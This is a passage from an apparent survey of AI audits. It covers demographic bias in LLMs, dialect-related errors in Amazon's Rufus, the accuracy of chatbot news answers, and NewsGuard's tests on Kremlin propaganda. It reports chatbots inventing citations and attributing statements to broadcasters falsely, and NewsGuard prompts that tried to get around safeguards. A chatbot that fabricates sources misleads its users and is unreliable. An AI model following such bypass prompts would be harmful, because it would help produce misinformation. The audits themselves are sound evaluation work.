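Other 2026 studies suggest that employers cannot assume a null result for one set of materials applies to different ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run. Inclusive language in a job advertisement led some of these models to favor non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that models favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones, a penalty that an audit limited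 to race and gender would have missed. It also reports that training models to behave as developers want had widened these differences.

### The user's name in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, examined whether ChatGPT treats its users differently depending on their names. First-person fairness means fairness toward the user, as opposed to a third person whom the system judges, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

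The researchers sorted the first messages of 1.1 million real chats into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a restaurant. They then generated new answers with six OpenAI models, changing only the user's name. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, received the request and two answers, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's, without labels showing which was which. It then assessed whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would.

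Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted one rate from the other:

net stereotype rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair fits its reverse)

One user asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. Suppose ChatGPT suggests education projects to 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, and engineering projects to the rest. If we randomly pair a response to a woman with a response to a man, the probability that the pair fits the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability that it fits the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net rate is the difference, 0.20. If men and women had the same chance of each answer, the net rate would be zero, even if many individual pairs fit the stereotype.

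The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent in a random sample of chats for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. In these stories, the main character's gender tended to match the user's. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

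So the study measures both portrayal and quality of service, but its evidence is better for portrayal. To check the judge, the researchers had people rate answers to prompts from public collections of chats, so that nobody had to read private ones. For gender they used 50 pairs of answers. They then compared the average human ratings with the judge's:

| What the judge rated | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
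|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes about Black people | 0.76 | 74% |
| Stereotypes about Asian people | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes about Hispanic people | 0.34 | 42% |
| Use of simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Use of technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The judge was therefore good at identifying gender stereotypes but poor at identifying stereotypes about Hispanic people. Agreement on direction is a rougher measure, because many ratings were close to zero and their sign meant little. The weak result for simpler language casts doubt on the study's finding that women received simpler language slightly more often than men.

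A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the rate of harm it reports is wrong. If it gave every pair exactly twice the human score, the correlation would be 1 but the judge would report twice as much harm. In an early version, the researchers showed the judge which answer was for which group, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The researchers compared the judge with people on stereotypes and style but not on the quality of answers, so the finding of equal quality depends on one OpenAI model's unvalidated judgment of another.

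### What follows from OpenAI auditing itself

Only OpenAI could have carried out this study, because outsiders don't have a million private chats or access to models at earlier stages of training. Using real prompts instead of invented ones was a major advantage, because it showed that stereotypes are rare in ordinary use and concentrated in creative writing. An auditor testing only job applications would not have discovered this.

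But the privacy protections for users also prevent anyone else from checking the results. OpenAI chose the tasks, names and judge, and it had an interest in finding little bias. It did publish results that weaken its case, including the judge's poor performance on stereotypes about Hispanic people, so there is no particular sign that it hid anything.

Eloundou and colleagues also published the hidden instructions that pass a user's profile to the model, so that others could repeat the method through the API with public prompts. Outsiders who did so would probably underestimate the bias, because the instructions reproduce only Custom Instructions, and GPT-4o-mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that providers at least release enough information for external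 researchers to study how development decisions affect fairness.

### Dialect and quality of service

Changing only the user's name doesn't test how a chatbot responds to differences in the way people write. Earlier studies had tested language models' responses to dialect. In one, Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the writers. The models associated people who wrote in African American English with less prestigious jobs and with crime.

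In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argued that such tests do not carry over to chatbots. People usually ask a chatbot to do something for them, not to sentence the person who wrote a tweet, so the relevant measure is whether it does the task equally well in every dialect. Tests of a well-known model may also be poor evidence about a product that uses a different model and its own search tools.

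They also found that the original tweets and their translations differed in more than dialect. The paid workers who translated the tweets into standard English were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the translations more formal. Many also removed swear words without being asked. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model might therefore have reacted to profanity or informality instead of dialect.

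Their own framework has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to reach it, either through its normal interface or by building a copy.
2. Collect questions that its users would really ask.
3. Rewrite them in the relevant dialects without changing their meaning.
4. Send them to the chatbot, repeating them if the answers vary, and define a good answer for that product.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

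The definition of a good answer has to fit the product. Refusing to give the answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be what a tutoring chatbot should do. Ideally, speakers of each dialect would write the test questions. Where this costs too much, Harvey and colleagues recommend Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a linguists' database of English dialects. They advise against using a language model for this because these models tend to exaggerate dialect.

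They tried the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using questions that Amazon had suggested or said shoppers were asking. They wrote the questions in standard American English and five other dialects, and made some versions less formal by removing capitals and punctuation or adding typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. Much of the problem came from questions that omitted the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 25 times out of 36, searching for other products instead. Like *Gender Shades*,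 the study compares error rates between groups, but it also identifies a specific problem to fix.

The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy matched the real assistant more than 90 percent of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification, though some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not reproduce the audit's most important measure, whether the answers were correct.

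Harvey and colleagues caution that their audit shows Rufus handles certain grammar badly but does not measure how often Black or Singaporean shoppers meet the problem. A program wrote the dialect versions of the questions, and some of these shoppers may write to a shopping assistant in standard English. The program also changed few features in Chicano English and left many of those questions identical to the originals, which made any difference in Rufus's answers harder to detect.

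### Everyday decisions by AI agents

All these auditors decided in advance where to look. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched a much wider range of situations in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, where an agent is a language model that makes choices on someone's behalf or plays a person in a simulation. They took 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days, and paired each separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, for 804 combinations.

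For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The situation could not mention or hint at the trait under test. The model also played 20 different characters from each group, and each character chose an option. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing a given option:

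gap = highest group rate − lowest group rate

In a situation about filling in the census, for example, 25 percent of very conservative characters filled it in online, compared with all characters in the other ideological groups. Across 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In nearly half of the situations in the atlas, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice.

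A fixed test about hiring would miss these patterns. Each choice seems trivial, but an agent that repeatedly made the same assumption about a real user could do cumulative harm. For instance, someone whose agent always phones instead of using a form would have fewer written records if they later needed to complain. The atlas measures portrayal, because the agents were playing invented people and nobody received worse service.

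Alexander and colleagues found 506 cases, but this number does not measure how common bias is, because they kept only situations with a statistically significant gap and let GPT-5.4 try up to three more times when it failed to produce one. With four attempts and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, a combination with no real bias would still pass about 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Chance alone could therefore have produced up to about 150 of the 804 possible cases.

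Most of the 506 are probably not due to chance, however. When the researchers repeated 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the order of the groups was generally the same in more than 90 percent of them. But the new models played the same characters, whose personalities and preferences a language model had written. If those descriptions contained stereotypes, other models would reproduce them by staying in character.

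The researchers paid 500 Americans to compare pairs of cases and choose which deserved closer review. Despite the word "crowd-audited", members of the public did not write or run the tests. The crowdsourced audit that Sandvig and colleagues had proposed would instead have had people use the platform themselves. Participants prioritized high-stakes cases and those in which a whole group behaved identically. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology.

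Participants noticed implications that could not be seen in a number. In a situation about a fishing tournament, one objected that the agents made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. But participants also overlooked stereotypes they believed. When female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren because a stranger was at the door, one participant thought this made women look fearful, and another thought it was realistic. Participants agreed very little with one another, choosing the same case in only 53 percent of repeated comparisons. Their rankings are therefore more useful for finding neglected cases than for deciding which are harmful.

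### Is a name a sound proxy for race?

The four main studies signal group membership in different ways, and each signal leaves something out:

| Study | Harm it measures | How it signals the group | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Allocation | Names, titles and pronouns | Reactions to other clues in an application |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Portrayal and quality of service | The user's first name | Reactions to how people write |
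| Harvey and colleagues | Quality of service | Grammar | Vocabulary, and how speakers of a dialect really write to chatbots |
| Alexander and colleagues | Portrayal | Characters from each group | How an agent treats a real user |

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different ways of signaling a user's demographic group are interchangeable. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, asking for medical, salary or legal advice for which the user's race and gender should not matter. They signaled that a user was Black or White through a first name, an explicit label or earlier conversations with people from that group. For Black users, they also asked the question in African American English.

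For each question, they measured how far each signal moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal. They then calculated how closely these shifts matched between signals. Names from three different lists had almost the same effect, with a correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit labels also had fairly similar effects (0.84), but the correlation between dialect and the other signals was only about 0.49. Dialect changes the wording of the question itself, while a name adds a line before it, so some of that difference may come from the wording rather than from race.

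When the researchers used the same kind of signal for race, the answers shifted in very similar ways for Black and White users, with an average correlation of 0.98. When they signaled the same race in different ways, the average correlation was only 0.66. The way they signaled race affected the answers more than which race they signaled. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favor Black users with some signals and White users with others.

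Names are thus a sound way to test whether a system reacts to names, but a weak proxy for race in general. This limitation matters more for chatbots than in hiring, where the screener normally sees a name and may act on it, although names can also suggest social class. When OpenAI did its study, ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats but the user's own writing in all of them.

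## Auditing how chatbots report the news, 2025 and 2026

News organizations are well placed to audit chatbots because they can compare an answer with the article it cites. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and academics published several large studies of this kind. Public broadcasters reported that 45 percent of chatbot answers had a significant fault, while a university team found that the original article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in AI summaries. These results seem to conflict mostly because the auditors asked the chatbots for different things and counted the results differently.

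### Matching a quotation to its article

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers chose 20 publishers, some of which blocked AI companies' web crawlers, and picked ten articles at random from each. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok.

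When the tools could not identify an article, they usually guessed instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented links, and others cited copies of an article on other websites, which deprives the original publisher of readers even when the text is right. Licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers correct citations.

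This design needs little human judgment, because each article has only one original headline and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so they knew that each article could be found. But this selection guaranteed that Google would pass the test, so the results cannot show how much better Google is than chatbots at finding articles in general. People also rarely paste a passage into a chatbot to ask where it came from. The test is strong evidence that chatbots are weak at citing sources, but it does not measure how often their ordinary answers about the news are misleading.

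### Thirty questions in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested chatbots on more ordinary questions. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to optional questions about local and national news. The main results cover only the core questions.

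The organizers started with a long list of popular searches by BBC audiences, added EBU data, and kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered. Examples include "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They did not consider difficulty, whereas *Stochastic lies* deliberately used questions about disinformation. They also had to fix the list well in advance to coordinate so many newsrooms, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots tend to handle badly.

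The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat with the default settings, but the test differed from ordinary use in two ways. They began each prompt with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" to see how chatbots treated the broadcasters' reporting. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites also lifted the blocks during the test.

The journalists did not see which chatbot had written an answer. They rated it on five criteria:

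- accuracy, with a separate rating for direct quotations;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims;
- the separation of opinion from fact;
- editorializing, meaning value judgments that the chatbot added and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster;
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer.

An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The headline figure, 45 percent, is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. The share with an issue of any kind was 81 percent.

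### Sourcing faults and factual errors

The published counts show that the chatbots failed in different ways:

| Share of answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 4% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
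| Context | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of general factual errors. Counting errors in quotations, each of the four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of its answers, and the combined rate was 20 percent. Without Gemini's answers, the headline figure would have been about 34 percent instead of 45 percent.

Gemini's main fault was poor sourcing. Forty-two percent of its answers had no link to a specific page, which automatically counted as a significant issue. Fifty-four percent contained a false or uncheckable claim about where the information came from, compared with at most 4 percent for any other chatbot. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed several statements to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

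The test may have encouraged Gemini to invent these attributions. BBC/EBU suggest that, when asked to use a particular broadcaster, Gemini worded its answer as if it had done so without finding that broadcaster's articles. All four chatbots received the same request, so the comparison between them is fair for prompts of this kind. But the broadcasters did not ask the questions without that request, so their results don't show how often Gemini would have invented such attributions for a user who simply asked about the fires.

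The other chatbots had sourcing problems too. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which did not appear in either source it cited. Perplexity's answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on a mumps outbreak in 2012, but referred to only three of them. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like these "ceremonial citations".

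These faults differ in how much harm they do. A missing link makes a true statement harder to check, while a false attribution can damage the organization named. For example, Gemini misrepresented the Swedish broadcaster SVT, which is supposed to be impartial, by listing it among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán.

Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Copilot also said in another answer that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

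A different list of questions could have produced a very different overall figure, however many answers the journalists rated. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26 to 67 percent. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45 percent everywhere, most would fall between about 36 and 54 percent. Language may explain some of the remaining variation, as may differences in how strictly journalists rated the answers. The organizers gave everyone the same definitions, worked examples and a video briefing. However, they reported no measure of agreement between raters, such as kappa, so readers cannot tell whether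 a newsroom was strict or received worse answers.

### Did the chatbots improve?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its results can be compared across the two rounds. Its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of 362 answers in the first round and 37 percent of 237 answers in the second. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 14 percentage points is about 6 to 22 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

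The evidence that the chatbots became more accurate is weaker. The rate of significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Gemini's rate fell from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The clearest gain was in separating opinion from fact, where the rate of significant issues fell from 12 to 3 percent.

The second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which would make the chatbots look better. But it used only free versions, while the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. This switch might hide some of the progress.

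The researchers said in the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that they were looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a UN event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The products described by those figures were already changing when the figures were published. ChatGPT's free version, for example, had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by mid-October 2025.

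### A quiz on the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on stories only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services (English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. Six models with web search then answered all 2,100 questions.

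| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The researchers tested the chatbots through APIs, so the scores may differ from what the apps would get. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions. The multiple-choice format is a more important limitation, since few users would list possible answers when asking a question. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options. Accuracy was 86.9 percent with the options and 70 to 71 percent without them.

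Lucky guesses explain little of this difference. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the five options for the rest. Its accuracy would be

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 5

At 86.9 percent accuracy, k is about 84 percent, so guessing adds only about 3 points. The options probably help mainly in other ways, such as by showing the model what kind of detail to look for or letting it rule out alternatives.

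Three LLM judges graded the free-response answers. All three agreed on 95 percent of them, but the researchers had not yet compared the judges' grades with human grades.

All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for each of the other languages. The models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article said that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but models used the figure of 10 to 12 percent from English sources. Part of the gap arose because the Hindi service covered more local stories, and sending the questions from US servers may have widened it.

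The sailors example also shows a weakness in using one article as the baseline. Two reliable sources can give different figures because they cover different dates or groups, and a chatbot that accurately reports the other source will be marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong". They used three LLMs to classify the errors, and attributed 33 percent to a relevant source with different details, 39 percent to a failure to find relevant material, and only 3 percent to misreading the right source. All three LLMs agreed on just over half of the classifications, so these shares are approximate, but most errors clearly arose in the search for sources.

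The high scores also depended on well-formed questions. The researchers altered a fact in some of the English questions, as a user who misremembers a story might. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the BBC article had attributed to another organization. The four models tested had answered 88 to 96 percent of the ordinary questions correctly. With the false premises, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 scored 19 percent, although the questions now included an option for insufficient information. The test used 100 deliberately misleading questions per model, so the scores do not measure how often real users receive a wrong answer.

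### Summaries of a given article

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the built-in summary features of Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity's browser, Comet. These features summarize the page on the screen, so they do not have to find a source. The researchers took political articles from 15 US news outlets across the political spectrum. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in each browser, asked for a summary and saved the result. They analyzed the 13,777 articles for which all three browsers had produced a valid summary, or 41,331 summaries in total, so pages that a browser refused to summarize did not count against it.

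GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. It marked a sentence as supported only if the article backed every fact in it, contradicted if the article conflicted with any fact, and unverifiable if the article neither confirmed nor denied one of the facts.

To validate these labels, two people independently checked 269 sentences. They agreed on 87 percent, with a kappa of 0.67. After they settled their differences, one of them labeled more sentences, bringing the total to 880 from 90 summaries. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human ones 94 percent of the time. The human labelers found 18.5 percent of the sentences in this sample unsupported, close to the 17.2 percent that GPT-5.5 found in the full set, so the model does not seem to have been much too lenient overall.

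| | Edge | Comet | Chrome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Sentences contradicted | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Sentences unverifiable | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported sentence | 74.7% | 57.9% | 87.9% | 73.5% |

The best browser depends on whether you count sentences or whole summaries. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced the most summaries with no unsupported sentences.

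Checking sentences one by one can also miss changes in emphasis. The summaries were generally more neutral than the articles, but they toned down 41 percent of articles favorable to Republicans and only 23 percent of those critical of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that praise often lies in the framing, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism is more often the substance of the article. This may not explain everything, since Edge introduced its summaries as "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. A more neutral summary can count as an improvement or a misrepresentation, depending on the audit's baseline.

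### From sentences to whole answers

An average of 82.8 percent supported sentences sounds reassuring, but people usually read a whole summary. If each sentence has a probability s of being supported and the errors are independent, the probability that a summary of n sentences contains at least one unsupported sentence is

P(at least one) = 1 − sⁿ

For ten sentences, close to the average in the hand-checked sample, this gives 1 − 0.828¹⁰, or about 85 percent.

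The actual figure was 73.5 percent, because errors are not independent. A complicated article or a page cluttered with other stories can cause several errors in the same summary, and a summary that confuses two speakers may do so more than once. When errors cluster like this, more summaries have none. At the extreme, all the errors would be in 17.2 percent of the summaries. Summaries also vary in length, and short ones have fewer chances to go wrong.

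An unsupported sentence can still be true. Most of the unsupported sentences made claims that the source article neither confirmed nor contradicted. One described the stock indexes Sensex and Nifty as "Indian", which is correct, but the article did not say so. Even a sentence that contradicts the article can be true. One summary gave the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, while the article had mistaken a chapter title for the book's title.

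In the hand-checked sample, the most common problem was misattribution, such as crediting two people with a statement that only one of them had made, and others were exaggeration and imprecise wording. Only 9 of the 163 unsupported sentences contained a claim that the article neither stated nor implied, but each was in a different summary, so 10 percent of the summaries had one. With only 90 summaries of 30 articles, the true share could plausibly be half or nearly twice that.

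The error rate for the same summaries therefore depends on the unit counted and the threshold for an error. It is 2.5 percent for contradicted sentences, 17 percent for unsupported sentences, about 10 percent for summaries with an invented claim, and 73.5 percent for summaries with any unsupported sentence.

### Why the headline figures differ

| | BBC/EBU | Suzgun and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
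|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question about the news | Choose a detail from that day's news | Summarize a given article |
| Unit | Whole answer | One fact | Sentence |
| Grader | Journalists | Software that checked the chosen option | GPT-5.5, checked against people |
| Faults in citing sources | Counted | Analyzed separately | Not applicable |
| Headline result | 45% of answers had a significant issue | 88% of answers were correct on average | 82.8% of sentences were supported |

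Xia and colleagues conclude that browser summaries are more accurate than earlier audits by journalists had suggested. But this compares a share of sentences with a share of answers, which are not directly comparable. Counting whole texts with any fault, however small, gives fairly close figures of 73.5 percent for the browsers and 81 percent for the broadcasters' test.

The BBC/EBU study's error rate per answer can also be converted to a rate per sentence. If each answer had ten sentences and errors were independent, a significant accuracy issue in 20 percent of answers would mean such an issue in about 2 percent of sentences (1 − 0.8^(1/10) = 0.022), close to the 2.5 percent of browser sentences that contradicted the article. The comparison is rough because the broadcasters did not report how long the answers were, and a sentence that contradicts the article may not seriously mislead anyone.

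Browser summaries are probably more accurate than answers to open questions, because the browser already has the right article, and Suzgun and colleagues found that most errors arise in finding it. But the gap is likely to be much smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

Sourcing accounts for much of the 45 percent. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 31 percent of answers, more than on any other criterion. A browser that summarizes one open page cannot make most of these sourcing errors. The journalists also marked down answers for missing context, which comparing individual sentences with an article would not detect.

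The study by Suzgun and colleagues had a better headline result than the broadcasters' study but found a higher rate of factual errors. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options, newer models answered 29 to 30 percent of the questions incorrectly, while the journalists found significant accuracy issues in 20 percent of answers. This difference does not mean that chatbots got worse, because each question in the later study depended on one exact detail from a recent article, whereas many of the broadcasters' questions had well-known answers.

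### Publishers as auditors

The broadcasters had an interest in the result. Chatbots compete with them for audiences, and the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several media organizations suing OpenAI over copyright. When the EBU published the study, it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and information integrity. Many of the journalists were also judging how a chatbot had treated their own employer's work, and may have been quicker than an ordinary reader to find fault. In one Dutch evaluation, the journalist objected to the phrase "positive developments" in an answer about climate change, because readers might think the broadcaster had taken a side.

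Parts of the design limited this bias. The organizers chose questions without regard to difficulty, which prevented them from picking ones that chatbots were likely to fail, and lifting the blocks on their websites made the chatbots' task easier. Project teams also checked every significant issue for clear evidence. They did not describe a similar search for faults the journalists had missed, so the check probably lowered the error rate more often than it raised it. However, the checkers worked for the same broadcasters.

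Hiding the chatbots' names helped less, because the journalists still knew a chatbot had written every answer. The organizers could have mixed in answers written by people and had the journalists rate them by the same rules. Like the identical control accounts in search audits, these answers would have provided a baseline, in this case for how many faults strict journalists find in any text.

The broadcasters' interest is easier to see in the publicity than in the ratings. In its press release, the EBU said that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but that figure includes answers that merely lacked a link or enough context. By a narrower measure in the report, 15 percent of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content introduced a significant inaccuracy into it. This measure leaves out some false attributions, so the true rate of misrepresentation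 is probably higher than 15 percent, but 45 percent is too high.

Outsiders can check this because BBC/EBU published the counts for each chatbot and criterion. Anyone who thinks that missing links should not count, or that Gemini distorts the average, can look at the other results separately. BBC/EBU also published the definitions of the ratings and a toolkit that lists the types of error. Other auditors could use both to run a similar test.

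They could not regrade the original answers, though, because the report includes only selected examples and does not point to a public set of answers and ratings. Asking the questions again would test newer versions of the chatbots. The two academic teams released their data, so a skeptic can examine individual judgments as well as totals. Releasing the answers would be especially valuable for an audit by an organization with a stake in the result.

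Organizations with different interests have since begun similar work. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Publishers also sometimes report results that go against their own interests. In August 2026, NPR, the US public radio network that took part in the broadcasters' study, published *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which describes a test where chatbots handled foreign falsehoods better than search engines did.

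## Auditing how chatbots handle propaganda, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network in 33 percent of their answers. The next month, a team of academics tested four chatbots on claims from the same network and found that 5 percent of the answers supported them. NewsGuard attributed the repeated claims to a deliberate effort to plant propaganda in the data that chatbots use, while the academics attributed them to a shortage of reliable information. Each team's choice of prompts affected both its error rate and its explanation.

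### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

The network is called Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". It consists of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. For NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), analysts picked 15 false claims that these sites had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways:

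- An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally.
- A "leading" prompt assumed that the claim was true and asked for details, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine.)
- A "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

Of the 450 answers (15 × 3 × 10), 151 repeated the false claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the Truth Social question.

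Some observers objected that leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this was intentional. Some people do go to chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to mass-produce false stories. These are good reasons to test all three kinds of prompt, but not to average the results. Someone who asks a leading question may come away misinformed, whereas a propagandist who asks for a false story already knows it is false, so the harm depends on whether anyone else reads it. NewsGuard did not publish a separate rate for each kind of prompt, so readers cannot tell how often the chatbots misled a person who simply asked whether a claim was true.

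NewsGuard also withheld the scores of individual chatbots. It argued that every chatbot it tested had the same underlying weaknesses, and that singling out the worst would suggest one company could solve an industry-wide problem. But without those scores, users could not tell whether their chatbot was among the worst, and other researchers could not compare their results with NewsGuard's for the same chatbots.

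In September 2025 the company began naming products. By then it considered a year of data robust enough to draw conclusions about each company, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The Decoder reported that Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims in 57 percent of its answers and Perplexity in 47 percent, compared with an average of 35 percent. That average weights every chatbot equally, regardless of how many people use it.

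### Refusals and the choice of claims

The 35 percent comes from NewsGuard's monthly audit for August 2025. The figure was 18 percent a year earlier, and NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average "fail rate" had doubled. However, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), published two weeks before that announcement, also counted answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim as fails. These non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero over the year, as chatbots began to search the web instead of declining to answer.

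| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
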